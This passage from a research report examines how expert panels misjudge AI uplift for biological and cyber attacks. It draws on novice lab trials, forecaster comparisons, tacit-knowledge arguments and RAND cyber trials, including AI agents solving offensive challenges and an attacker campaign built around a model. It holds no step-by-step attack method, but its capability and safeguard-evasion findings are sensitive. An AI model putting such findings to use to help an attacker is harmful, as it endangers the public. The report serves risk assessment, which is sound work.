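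The Cybench figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last row comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Beam with several other models. All of them exceeded the expert reference. The report describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

A three-hour horizon on METR's measure means that the AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, not that it can work for three hours. The tasks are mainly in software and research engineering, so the figure can't be applied to laboratory work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that human professionals routinely manage much longer tasks than AI can. If an attacker needed five such tasks in a row, and nobody noticed or corrected a mistake, an AI with an 80% success rate on each would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈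 33%).

For cyberattacks, the record should also include tests on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an AI must carry out many steps of an intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute runs such tests, which are closer to a real attack than separate puzzles are. The record should include whether the range had active defenders and how much computing time the AI used. Otherwise, an expert who assumes a defended network will read too much into a success on an undefended one.

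The table also shows how quickly such a record goes out of date. By October 2026, the METR result was five months old and the Cybench result was a year old. An organiser who presented these figures as the limit of current AI would give the panel another outdated anchor.

### Imagining a faultless assistant

Experts can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI with an impressive score never fails. The o3 model did better than almost all the virologists on their own questions, yet it got more than half of the test wrong. The test was deliberately hard, and the virologists got nearly four in five questions wrong. An attacker who followed o3's answers without checking them would often go wrong.

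In a likely example from the pilot, an expert in the higher group wrote that solving the four-hour problem "pattern-matches as very impressive to me", but admitted that they didn't follow every stage of it. This expert put the criminal group's chance of success at 60%, up from 45% for the previous task. The estimate may be right, but the expert justified it partly by how difficult the problem seemed, and said little about what the AI would do for the attacker.

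Some high scores also overstate what the models can do on new problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can repair real software. Given only the description of a bug, models named the faulty file far more often for projects in the test than for other projects, which suggests that they had memorised parts of the test. Researchers have estimated that leaked solutions and weak checks inflated success rates severalfold.

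A capability condition can prevent some of these misjudgments by stating what the AI still gets wrong. The questionnaire could say that an AI at the middle of the ladder usually fails at harder tasks and doesn't always notice when it has failed. For an AI at the top, it should tell experts that solving every task in a test does not mean solving every problem in an attack.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

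The best-established remedy is to ask about the date and the effect in separate questions. The 2025 biorisk study shows that this is practical, and the separation kept its risk estimates usable after the timing forecasts failed. But no comparison group answered a combined question, so the study can't show how much the separation reduced anchoring.

Organisers can also list the faults that the expert should assume are gone. A question might say, "The AI completes tasks of this difficulty at least nine times in ten, does not refuse, and can use the same software as the group. It has no inside knowledge of the victim." Without the last sentence, the expert might assume that the AI has no limitations at all. Murray and colleagues already specify reliability and access in this way, but they have not compared the answers with those of experts who saw a vaguer description.

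Demonstrations labelled by year might correct experts' outdated impressions of AI better than a description would. The organisers could show models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 attempting the same harmless task, with typical failures as well as successes. Showing only a developer's recording of its best attempt would encourage experts to overestimate AI. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) gives a similar history, tracing two years of test results in which models reached and then passed expert scores in biology. Such material would probably help, but a trend is most relevant to forecasting dates. When a question already states what the AI can do, the trend is mainly useful for convincing experts that last year's faults may have gone.

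Another option is to ask about current and future systems in separate blocks. In the first block, experts estimate how much the best current model adds and list the faults that limit it. In the second, they consider a stated future capability and say which of those faults would remain. This lets them record what they know about current AI, but their estimate in the first block could anchor their answers in the second. Putting a few days between the blocks, or asking half the panel about the future system first, would help to reveal this effect. The design is plausible but untested for estimates of attack uplift.

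The institute also asked 264 experts and generalist forecasters twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which credit cards rank at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the generalists' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74% of people stayed within one level of their first forecast. Views of AI therefore move within a year, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the newer ones are more accurate.

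Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues also showed their forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and surveyed them again. Of the original 77, 65 responded. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, compared with the 5% who had succeeded in 2025. Lowering their forecasts was a reasonable response to the low success rate. But they may have expected only a small rise by 2030 because they were again anchoring on the models of 2025, this time on a measured result. Repeating the trial with newer models would help distinguish between these explanations.

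Organisers could test most of these remedies cheaply. They could show the dated record to a randomly chosen half of a large panel, ask everyone to forecast the next major model's score on a test, and have the result within months. If the group shown the record forecast more accurately, that would support using it, but only for judgments of what AI can do. To test whether the record also improves estimates of how much AI helps with an attack step, organisers would need to run an uplift trial on a similar task.

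### Expiry dates for estimates

Every published estimate should have an expiry date, but some parts of it go out of date sooner than others. An estimate such as "current AI raises the chance of success at this step to 45%" may be out of date as soon as a stronger model appears. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months, it grows by about 80% in six months. Estimates tied to a stated capability can stay valid through several model releases.

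Conditional estimates eventually go out of date. Victims improve their defences, criminals change their methods, and experience with real models shows whether those that solve the task also have the other abilities experts assumed. A new model can therefore be a reason to ask the panel again, even if the panel has already judged its score level.

A panel can sensibly set both an expiry date for each estimate and a list of events that would end it sooner. A panel that finishes in October 2026 might mark its estimate for current AI as valid until the next major release or the end of March 2027, whichever comes first. It might keep its conditional estimates for a year, unless a model solves the hardest task on the ladder or an uplift trial measures the same step. The panel needs to define "major", for example as a model that moves up at least one level, because developers release minor versions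 too often to recall a panel each time.

When an estimate expires, the organisers can ask some of the same experts two or three of the old questions instead of repeating the whole study. They can also ask what the experts have learned about AI since. If the answers and reasons have hardly changed, the organisers can extend the expiry date. If the experts now give much higher estimates for the same capability, the organisers also need to review the old figures for the other steps.

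## How subject experts misjudge novices and the help AI gives them

An expert who knows what current AI can do may still misjudge the person using it. Many questions about biological attacks concern novices, because AI might let untrained people do work that normally takes years of practice. To answer them, a virologist on the panel has to judge how well a beginner would do in a laboratory with and without AI. The best check on such judgments so far is an uplift trial whose result experts tried to predict.

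### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

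The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also had a warm-up task and a measurement task. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no method, so participants had to find one, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items. Staff then assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

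Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task. The differences come from the paper, which calculated them before rounding:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4.2 points |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | +13.6 points |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points |
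| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 points |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 points |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Five people in the internet-only group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 7 in favour of the AI group.

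The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was 17 percentage points, unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.025). But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for making more than one.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

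An assessor can't simply multiply these figures along a chain of attack steps. In the internet-only group, the success rates for the three core tasks multiply to about 1.2%, yet 6.6% of the group completed all three. The product is too low because each rate is a share of everyone who started, and people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at another. An assessor shouldn't cube the 1.4 either. That would give almost 3, while the researchers' estimate for all three core tasks together is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

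### What experts and forecasters expected

Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The trial's designers had also assumed success rates to decide how many people to recruit.

| Source of the estimate | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gap |
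|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (medians) | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists (medians) | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were nearly right about how many people with only the internet would succeed. The virologists, who know the most about such work, expected more than four times as many to succeed as actually did.

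The trial's designers assumed from pilot simulations that AI would help most with assembling DNA, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and least with growing cells, raising it from 53% to 58%. In the trial, AI users did slightly worse than the others at assembling DNA, and their biggest advantage was in growing cells. An assessor who used these estimates to decide which step to protect would probably have chosen the wrong one.

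### Errors of level and errors of uplift

An error of level is a mistake about the chance of success in one situation, either without AI or with it. An error of uplift is a mistake about the difference between the two. If the with-AI estimate is too high by one amount and the without-AI estimate by another, the error of uplift is the first amount minus the second. Using the medians, this gives:

Virologists: 34.8 − 23.4 = 11.4 points too high

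Superforecasters: 10.8 − 1.4 = 9.4 points too high

The virologists were much further off than the superforecasters on novices' success rates both with AI and with the internet alone, but only slightly further off on the gap between the two rates. About two-thirds of the error in the virologists' with-AI estimate was already present in their internet-only estimate, so their largest mistake was about what novices can do without AI. The superforecasters judged that ability well, and most of their error came from overestimating how much AI would help.

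How an assessor uses the estimates determines which error matters more. Using the virologists' 40% in a chain of attack steps, instead of the correct 5.2%, would overstate the chance of the whole attack nearly eightfold. An assessor who wanted only the uplift could add the virologists' 10 points to the measured 6.6%. The result, 16.6%, is close to the superforecasters' 16% but still about three times the actual 5.2%.

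If uplift is measured as a ratio instead, the virologists did better than the superforecasters. The virologists' medians imply that AI makes success 1.33 times as likely, which almost matches the researchers' later estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI doubles the chance. But the virologists came close partly because their baseline was inflated, which makes a gain of 10 points proportionally small, so this one result doesn't show that virologists are good judges of uplift.

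A gap between medians is also only a rough guide to the uplift that individuals expected. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | Without AI | With AI | Expected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| B | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| C | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 5 points |

The gap between the two medians is 20 points, but the median forecaster expects an uplift of only 5 points. The real forecasts may contain a similar distortion. For the virologists and biosecurity experts combined, the medians were 20% and 40%, twice the gap for the virologists alone. To compare groups on uplift, researchers should calculate each person's expected uplift and then take the median.

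### Why skilled people misjudge beginners

Psychologists call the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something the "curse of knowledge". In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with varying experience to predict how long beginners would take over a complex task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions and tended to underestimate the time. Techniques intended to correct the error did little to help them. People with moderate experience may be better judges, perhaps because they still remember what went wrong when they were learning.

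Practice turns many small decisions into habits, so an expert who lists the stages of a task can leave out the places where a beginner would get stuck. Experts may also picture the wrong beginner. A virologist's idea of a novice probably comes from students, who have a tested method to follow and someone to ask when an experiment fails, but the people in the trial had neither. A virologist who answered 30% could have been wrong about people working alone even if that figure was right for new students in a well-run laboratory.

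Small errors at each stage also compound. In an invented example, if 40% of the people who reached each of three stages completed it, about 6% would complete all three. An expert who estimated 67% for each stage would predict 30%. The virologists could have reached their answer in this way without any single estimate seeming absurd.

Some evidence from the trial fits this explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have been much harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had indicated. But they also report that people with only the internet did far better than anticipated at growing cells, a task often thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor. (Their planning figure was 53% and the actual figure was 55%, so the surprise must relate to other expectations.) Experts may therefore overrate novices at some tasks and underrate them at others, and lowering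 all their estimates by the same amount would not correct this.

The forecasters' scores also suggest that knowledge of virology didn't help. Parry and colleagues scored the forecasters on 12 questions whose answers were known after the trial. The best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If the three groups had been equally good, the chance of no virologist being among the best 15 would have been less than 2%. However, the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned the same trial, so one mistaken belief about novices could have spoiled a forecaster's whole score.

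### Why novices gained less from AI than expected

Experts also have to imagine how a beginner would use the AI. A virologist who tries a model can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and choose useful follow-ups. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not be able to do any of this. An expert who judges a model by their own conversations with it may overestimate how much it would help a novice, even if they are right about what information it can provide.

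Good results on computer-based tasks could strengthen that impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory work. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. An expert who knew of such results might reasonably have expected more than the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. Yet even on the computer-based tasks, the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them to full effect.

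The same thing may have happened in the laboratory. When participants chose materials for assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect information. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but was no quicker to request the right ones. Two in five AI users never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

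Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Experts making forecasts are in some ways like the participants without AI, because they may know that a model scores well on tests without having watched a beginner depend on it for weeks.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gives a different account of why participants failed. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for assembling DNA had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most of the others seemed to have failed at the practical work. But many had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their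 last attempt, and another four used the wrong method.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 56 had made the right choice, the same 12 successes would have meant a rate of 21%. The 41% may overstate beginners' practical skills, because people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Still, bad advice seems to have contributed to the failures, along with inexperience in the laboratory.

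Experts who think novices failed because of clumsy technique will expect a better-informed future model to make little difference, while those who blame wrong advice will expect it to help much more. Both groups could give the same estimate for the models of 2025, so organisers need to ask experts why they think the novices failed.

### How much the forecasts and the trial can show

The differences between groups of forecasters are uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found no statistically significant difference, either for the internet alone (P = 0.18) or with AI (P = 0.065). These tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, so they don't directly test the medians. The researchers also drew repeated random samples from the forecasts. In more than 75% of the samples, the groups came out in the same order, with the superforecasters'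 medians lowest and the virologists' highest, which supports that ranking but doesn't establish it.

The trial gives firmer evidence about how often novices succeed than about how much AI helps them. Five of 76 people succeeded, which suggests a true rate of roughly 3% to 14% for similar novices under the same conditions. The virologists' 30% is well outside that range. But so few people completed all three core tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the baseline was so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The superforecasters' medians imply an effect of about that size, so although they were wrong about the trial's result, they may have been closer to AI's true effect.

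It is also unclear how well the trial represents a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier. But they had only 156 hours and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, while a determined person could spend much longer on the work and on learning to use the AI. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, partly because people are slow to learn how to use them. One trial of one kind of work also can't show whether network intrusion specialists misjudge inexperienced hackers in the same way.

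The models used in the trial are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. These better answers are a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat, but they don't show what beginners would achieve with the newer models.

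Repeating the trial would take considerable effort, since the first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it was running. The organiser who wrote for METR recommends running such trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any particular model. The internet-only result should stay useful for longer than the result with AI, because beginners without AI are unlikely to improve as quickly as the models do. A panel could use it to check experts' baselines for similar laboratory work, which is where the virologists made their largest error.

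## How AI researchers misjudge laboratory and operational difficulty

An AI expert on a panel may know what the models can do but have never grown a cell culture or tried to stay hidden in a company's network. Such an expert may treat a correct written answer as equivalent to completing the task. For example, after reading that a model beats virologists on a test of laboratory problems, they may conclude that anyone with the model can do a virologist's work.

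To complete a step, an attacker needs correct instructions and must also carry them out:

P(step completed) = P(correct instructions) × P(carried out, given correct instructions)

Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of getting correct instructions from 40% to 90%, and the novice carries out correct instructions successfully 15% of the time. The chance of completing the step then rises from 6% to 13.5%, an uplift of 7.5 points. An AI expert who has only seen the written answers improve might estimate an uplift closer to 50 points. But if the AI also coaches the novice through the work and doubles the chance of carrying out the instructions to 30%, the chance of completing the step with AI is 27% and the uplift is 21 points. Much of the debate over biological attacks is about how low a novice's chance of carrying out correct instructions is and how far AI can raise it.

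### From a written answer to a finished task

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the skill needed to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices. It notes that earlier studies had generally tested whether AI helped people to develop hypothetical attack scenarios or laboratory protocols. Written plans are much cheaper to assess than weeks of practical work, but they leave a lot undone:

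| Obstacle | What a good answer provides | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | A list of what the work needs | Obtain everything and keep it working |
| Manual skill | A description of the technique | Practise until the results are reliable |
| Recognising failure | A list of likely faults | Notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately |
| Repeated attempts | Suggestions for the next attempt | Find the time, money and patience for it |
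| Coordination | A plan that divides up the work | Make each stage produce what the next one needs |
| Avoiding detection | General advice | Go for months without a slip |

Even manual work that sounds simple can be hard. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based partly on interviews with biosecurity experts, that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to move small amounts of liquid properly. A protocol may tell them to do it gently, but how gently depends on the material and the tool. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerates a little and that basic coordination is enough for most solutions. Most novices in the Active Site trial passed the liquid-handling warm-up, which supports the reader's view for the simplest tasks.

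Recognising failure may matter more than dexterity because it determines how much people gain from trying again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone who notices each failure so late that they have time for only three attempts has about a 27% chance. Someone who keeps repeating a mistake without noticing it may never succeed.

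Success in the laboratory is also only part of an attack, so an AI expert who considered only the laboratory figures would miss other factors that limit the risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the GovAI study that Murray and colleagues discuss, estimates that about 20% of people with a PhD in laboratory biology could make a virus in a laboratory, compared with about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. In a scenario where AI coaches laboratory work and helps with operational planning, these shares rise to 40% and 11%. Yet the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises only from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. It stays that low because Righetti assumes that very few capable people would try, that the authorities would stop some of them, and that only about a fifth of attacks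 would start an epidemic.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lack of it has held back weapons programmes more than any lack of information or technology. She notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would let untrained groups make biological weapons.

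Her main examples are the Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons, which scientists at a Russian institute designed for other facilities to produce. The producers received extensive protocols and samples but couldn't make the weapons until the designers came to help in person. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the local plant and conditions took three additional years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

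Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains this by where the knowledge is held. Some belongs to individuals, who may not realise which of their habits make an experiment work. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some is part of how an organisation runs its work. Newcomers learn much of it only by working beside people who have it. Secret programmes have particular trouble because most start with little expertise, and the precautions that hide them also make it harder for their members to learn.

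Kathleen Vogel made a related argument in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013. She discusses a 2002 experiment in which virologists made poliovirus from commercially available materials. Many people took the published description as a sign that terrorists could do the same. But the experiment depended on one preparation that the researchers had learned to judge by sight and other sensory cues. People without that skill failed to repeat the work, even with free access to the materials and written protocols. Vogel also describes the construction of a bacterial genome, published in 2008, which took ten researchers several years with help from three companies.

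Vogel was criticising intelligence and policy analysts, nine years before ChatGPT appeared. She says they saw a rapidly growing threat because they concentrated on written knowledge and the availability of materials, both of which were increasing fast. The United States had responded by recruiting more life scientists as advisers, but apparently not people who study how technical skills develop and spread. So AI experts aren't the only people who make this error, though watching test scores double might make them prone to it.

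The Soviet case is strong evidence that documents alone are not enough, because the producers had the samples and state backing and still needed help. It is weaker evidence about a small group today, because the Soviet plants were producing weapons for a state, and an attacker with a more modest aim might need to master less. An AI system can also answer questions, which a written protocol can't. That puts it somewhere between a document and a visiting scientist, but cases from before such systems existed can't show which it is closer to.

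Olvera adds the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had about $1 billion and a team that included microbiologists. Its attempted anthrax attack harmed nobody. The cult had started with a harmless strain and made several other mistakes, some of which may have come from ignorance rather than a lack of practical skill. If so, the case shows that money and general expertise weren't enough, but it doesn't show that better advice would have been useless.

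### The reply that AI can coach

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, deny that developing a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and to efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens. They used such cases to draw up a list of "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words, including how to acquire materials and perform technical procedures. They conclude that three models from 2024 could accurately guide users through making a live virus.

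That conclusion rests on the models' written guidance. Brent and McKelvey did not have novices follow it in a laboratory, so their test can't show how many would succeed. The Norwegian case does show that one untrained person learned difficult practical work, but we know about him because he carried out an attack. People who tried similar work and gave up are less likely to have been noticed. He was also doing chemistry, and Olvera points out that a trace of contamination that a chemist could usually ignore can multiply in a biological culture and ruin it.

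The Virology Capabilities Test is better evidence that AI could act as a coach, because it tests troubleshooting, which is what a supervisor helps a student with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material. In the version it describes, 172 of the 279 questions require the model to interpret an image. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107, so the images aren't the only source of difficulty.

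A high score on the whole test shows that a model can often work out what went wrong when given a good description and a clear image. This undermines the claim that AI knows only what is in textbooks. But in the test, a virologist has already noticed the problem and selected the relevant details, which a novice would have to do alone. The test also doesn't require anyone to act on the answer. Developers sometimes report scores for only the text questions, as the Beam report does, and those scores are no evidence that the model can interpret images.

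Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that even a good adviser would be enough. She argues that users without basic knowledge can't tell correct advice from incorrect, and that correct advice doesn't give them the skill to adapt a procedure to local conditions. The first objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes. The second depends on how well a model can guide someone through an adjustment while they work, which a written test can't measure.

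AI may also do the parts of the work that take place on a computer. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this at RAND with seven language models working as agents that could run software and act on the results. The agents first had to choose suitable biological software for various jobs. Many scored about 80% on plain questions, but all did worse when the same kind of choice was part of a realistic research scenario. Refusals explain only some of the drop, because even models that answered nearly everything did noticeably worse.

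The agents then had to operate two specialist programs, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. They could, but most could not do so consistently. Many failures came from mishandling data or working without supervision, not from ignorance of biology. Giving the agents more biological information sometimes helped, but on one task many seemed to do worse with it. Lee and colleagues infer that even a knowledgeable user may struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

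These results suggest that novices may soon be able to use software that used to need a specialist. They don't directly measure the difficulty of physical work, because the tasks ended when the program produced its output. Somebody would still have to make the protein and test whether it behaved as predicted. An AI expert can reasonably give a high with-AI estimate for a design step, but should not be as confident about the step of physically making what was designed.

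Even the most sceptical experts whom Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make practical skill easier to transfer one day. Today's automated laboratories are built for particular projects, and experts have to recalibrate them for each new procedure. Anyone asking experts about future AI should therefore specify whether the attacker also has access to an automated laboratory. Otherwise, an AI expert may assume that an attacker with a better model also has the robots.

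### Why cyberattacks are different

In a cyberattack, an AI system's written answer can be used directly. If the system writes a program, it can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds. The attacker needs no manual skill and usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked. AI experts' knowledge of the models is therefore more relevant to cyberattacks than to laboratory work. Some operational difficulties remain, such as avoiding the defenders and turning access into money.

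*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people of differing skill a set of security challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half the participants could use leading AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI.

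On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither the differences in speed nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant.

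A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If 38% of 40 novices completed the chain with AI and 20% of another 40 completed it without, the 95% margin of error for the 18-point difference would be about 20 points. The comparison between the 18-point difference and the 5-point one is even less certain, because it combines the errors of both. The result is consistent with AI helping novices most, but it doesn't establish that.

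Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than improving their performance equally throughout. An assessor who applied the gain on an early question to every later step would overstate how much AI helps. If AI also persuades more people to attempt an attack, an assessor could count that motivation twice, once in the number of attackers and again in the chance of success.

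Safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. But in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, refusals did not seem to keep novices from most of the relevant information, according to Scale AI, which helped run the study. Since with-AI estimates usually assume an unrestricted model, experts shouldn't treat the gain in the RAND trial as the most its models could provide.

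Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs. Using newer models, available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas human participants with eight hours and a chatbot had failed at the harder ones. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only minimally, to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

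The follow-up had no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift the way the trial did. But it undermines one objection from the March 2025 pilot, where some experts thought criminals would gain little because getting good work out of a language model takes rare skill. The user needed hardly any skill, at least for these challenges. The test was still artificial, because nobody was defending the systems. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. A real attacker could do that too, but it makes a model look more capable than it would on an untouched system.

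### Whether cyber tests measure real risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many researchers treat success on a cyber test as direct evidence of danger. A test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but to estimate the risk, assessors also need to know how often attackers would use that ability and how much damage they would do.

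Fraudulent emails are one of their examples. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reports of such fraud in 2023, although language models write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022. Another organisation's count rose until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. If so, access to cheap domains may have limited these criminals more than writing the emails did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption of AI is another possible explanation for the lack of a surge.

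They also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 100 questions of the sort an attacker might ask an assistant during an intrusion. The models answered at least 90% of them, and the two best were right about half the time. Someone looking only at those scores might have been alarmed. After considering how attackers would use such help, the researchers judged the risk to be moderate. The agent results of 2026 change some of the reasons they gave:

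| What makes attackers adopt AI | Judgment of chatbot help in 2025 | Results with agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | No significant reduction | Less than $20 for all of RAND's challenges |
| Larger scale | No dramatic increase | Little supervision needed, but nobody tested attacks on many targets |
| Ease of use | Complete novices still can't carry out a whole attack | No security knowledge needed for RAND's challenges |
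| Getting past defences | No change expected | Not tested against active defenders |

Tests on practice networks also suggest that AI agents are easy to use. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that giving agents more computing time improved their results, with no technical sophistication needed from the operator. The objections about cost and skill are therefore much weaker than they were. The objection about defences still stands, and Sperisen and colleagues themselves say that future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

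Real attackers have begun to use agents. Anthropic says it disrupted an espionage campaign in November 2025 in which the attackers built software around its model to link the stages of an attack. According to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, the semi-autonomous agent needed little human direction. One campaign is enough to show that such attacks are possible outside a test, but not to estimate how common they are or how much harm they add.

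When a panel estimates single steps, much of this critique applies to other questions. The with-AI estimate already assumes that the attacker uses the AI, so doubts about adoption should lower the expected number of AI-assisted attacks rather than the chance of success at a step. Concerns about active defenders do belong in the step estimate.

### Do AI experts give higher estimates?

The claim that AI experts misjudge laboratory and operational difficulty is plausible, but the evidence for it is largely indirect. An introduction to Olvera's essay suggests that parts of the AI safety community may overestimate the near-term threat from biological weapons, but it does not measure anyone's estimates. To show that AI experts make this error, researchers would need to ask AI experts and subject experts about the same steps and compare both groups' answers with a measured result.

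The main forecasting studies can't provide that comparison. Parry and colleagues did not have a separate group of AI researchers forecast the Active Site trial. Righetti's reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters, and Murray and colleagues recruited cybersecurity experts for their panels. The error is therefore inferred from the gap between tests and practice, and these studies neither confirm nor measure it.

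The Active Site forecasts also give a reason not to assume which group would forecast higher success rates. Virologists know the practical work best, yet their median forecasts were the furthest above the actual success rates. AI experts might have forecast even higher rates, or they might have been more cautious because they have seen models fail at long tasks. In cyber, an AI expert who expected agents to solve the RAND challenges within a year would have been right.

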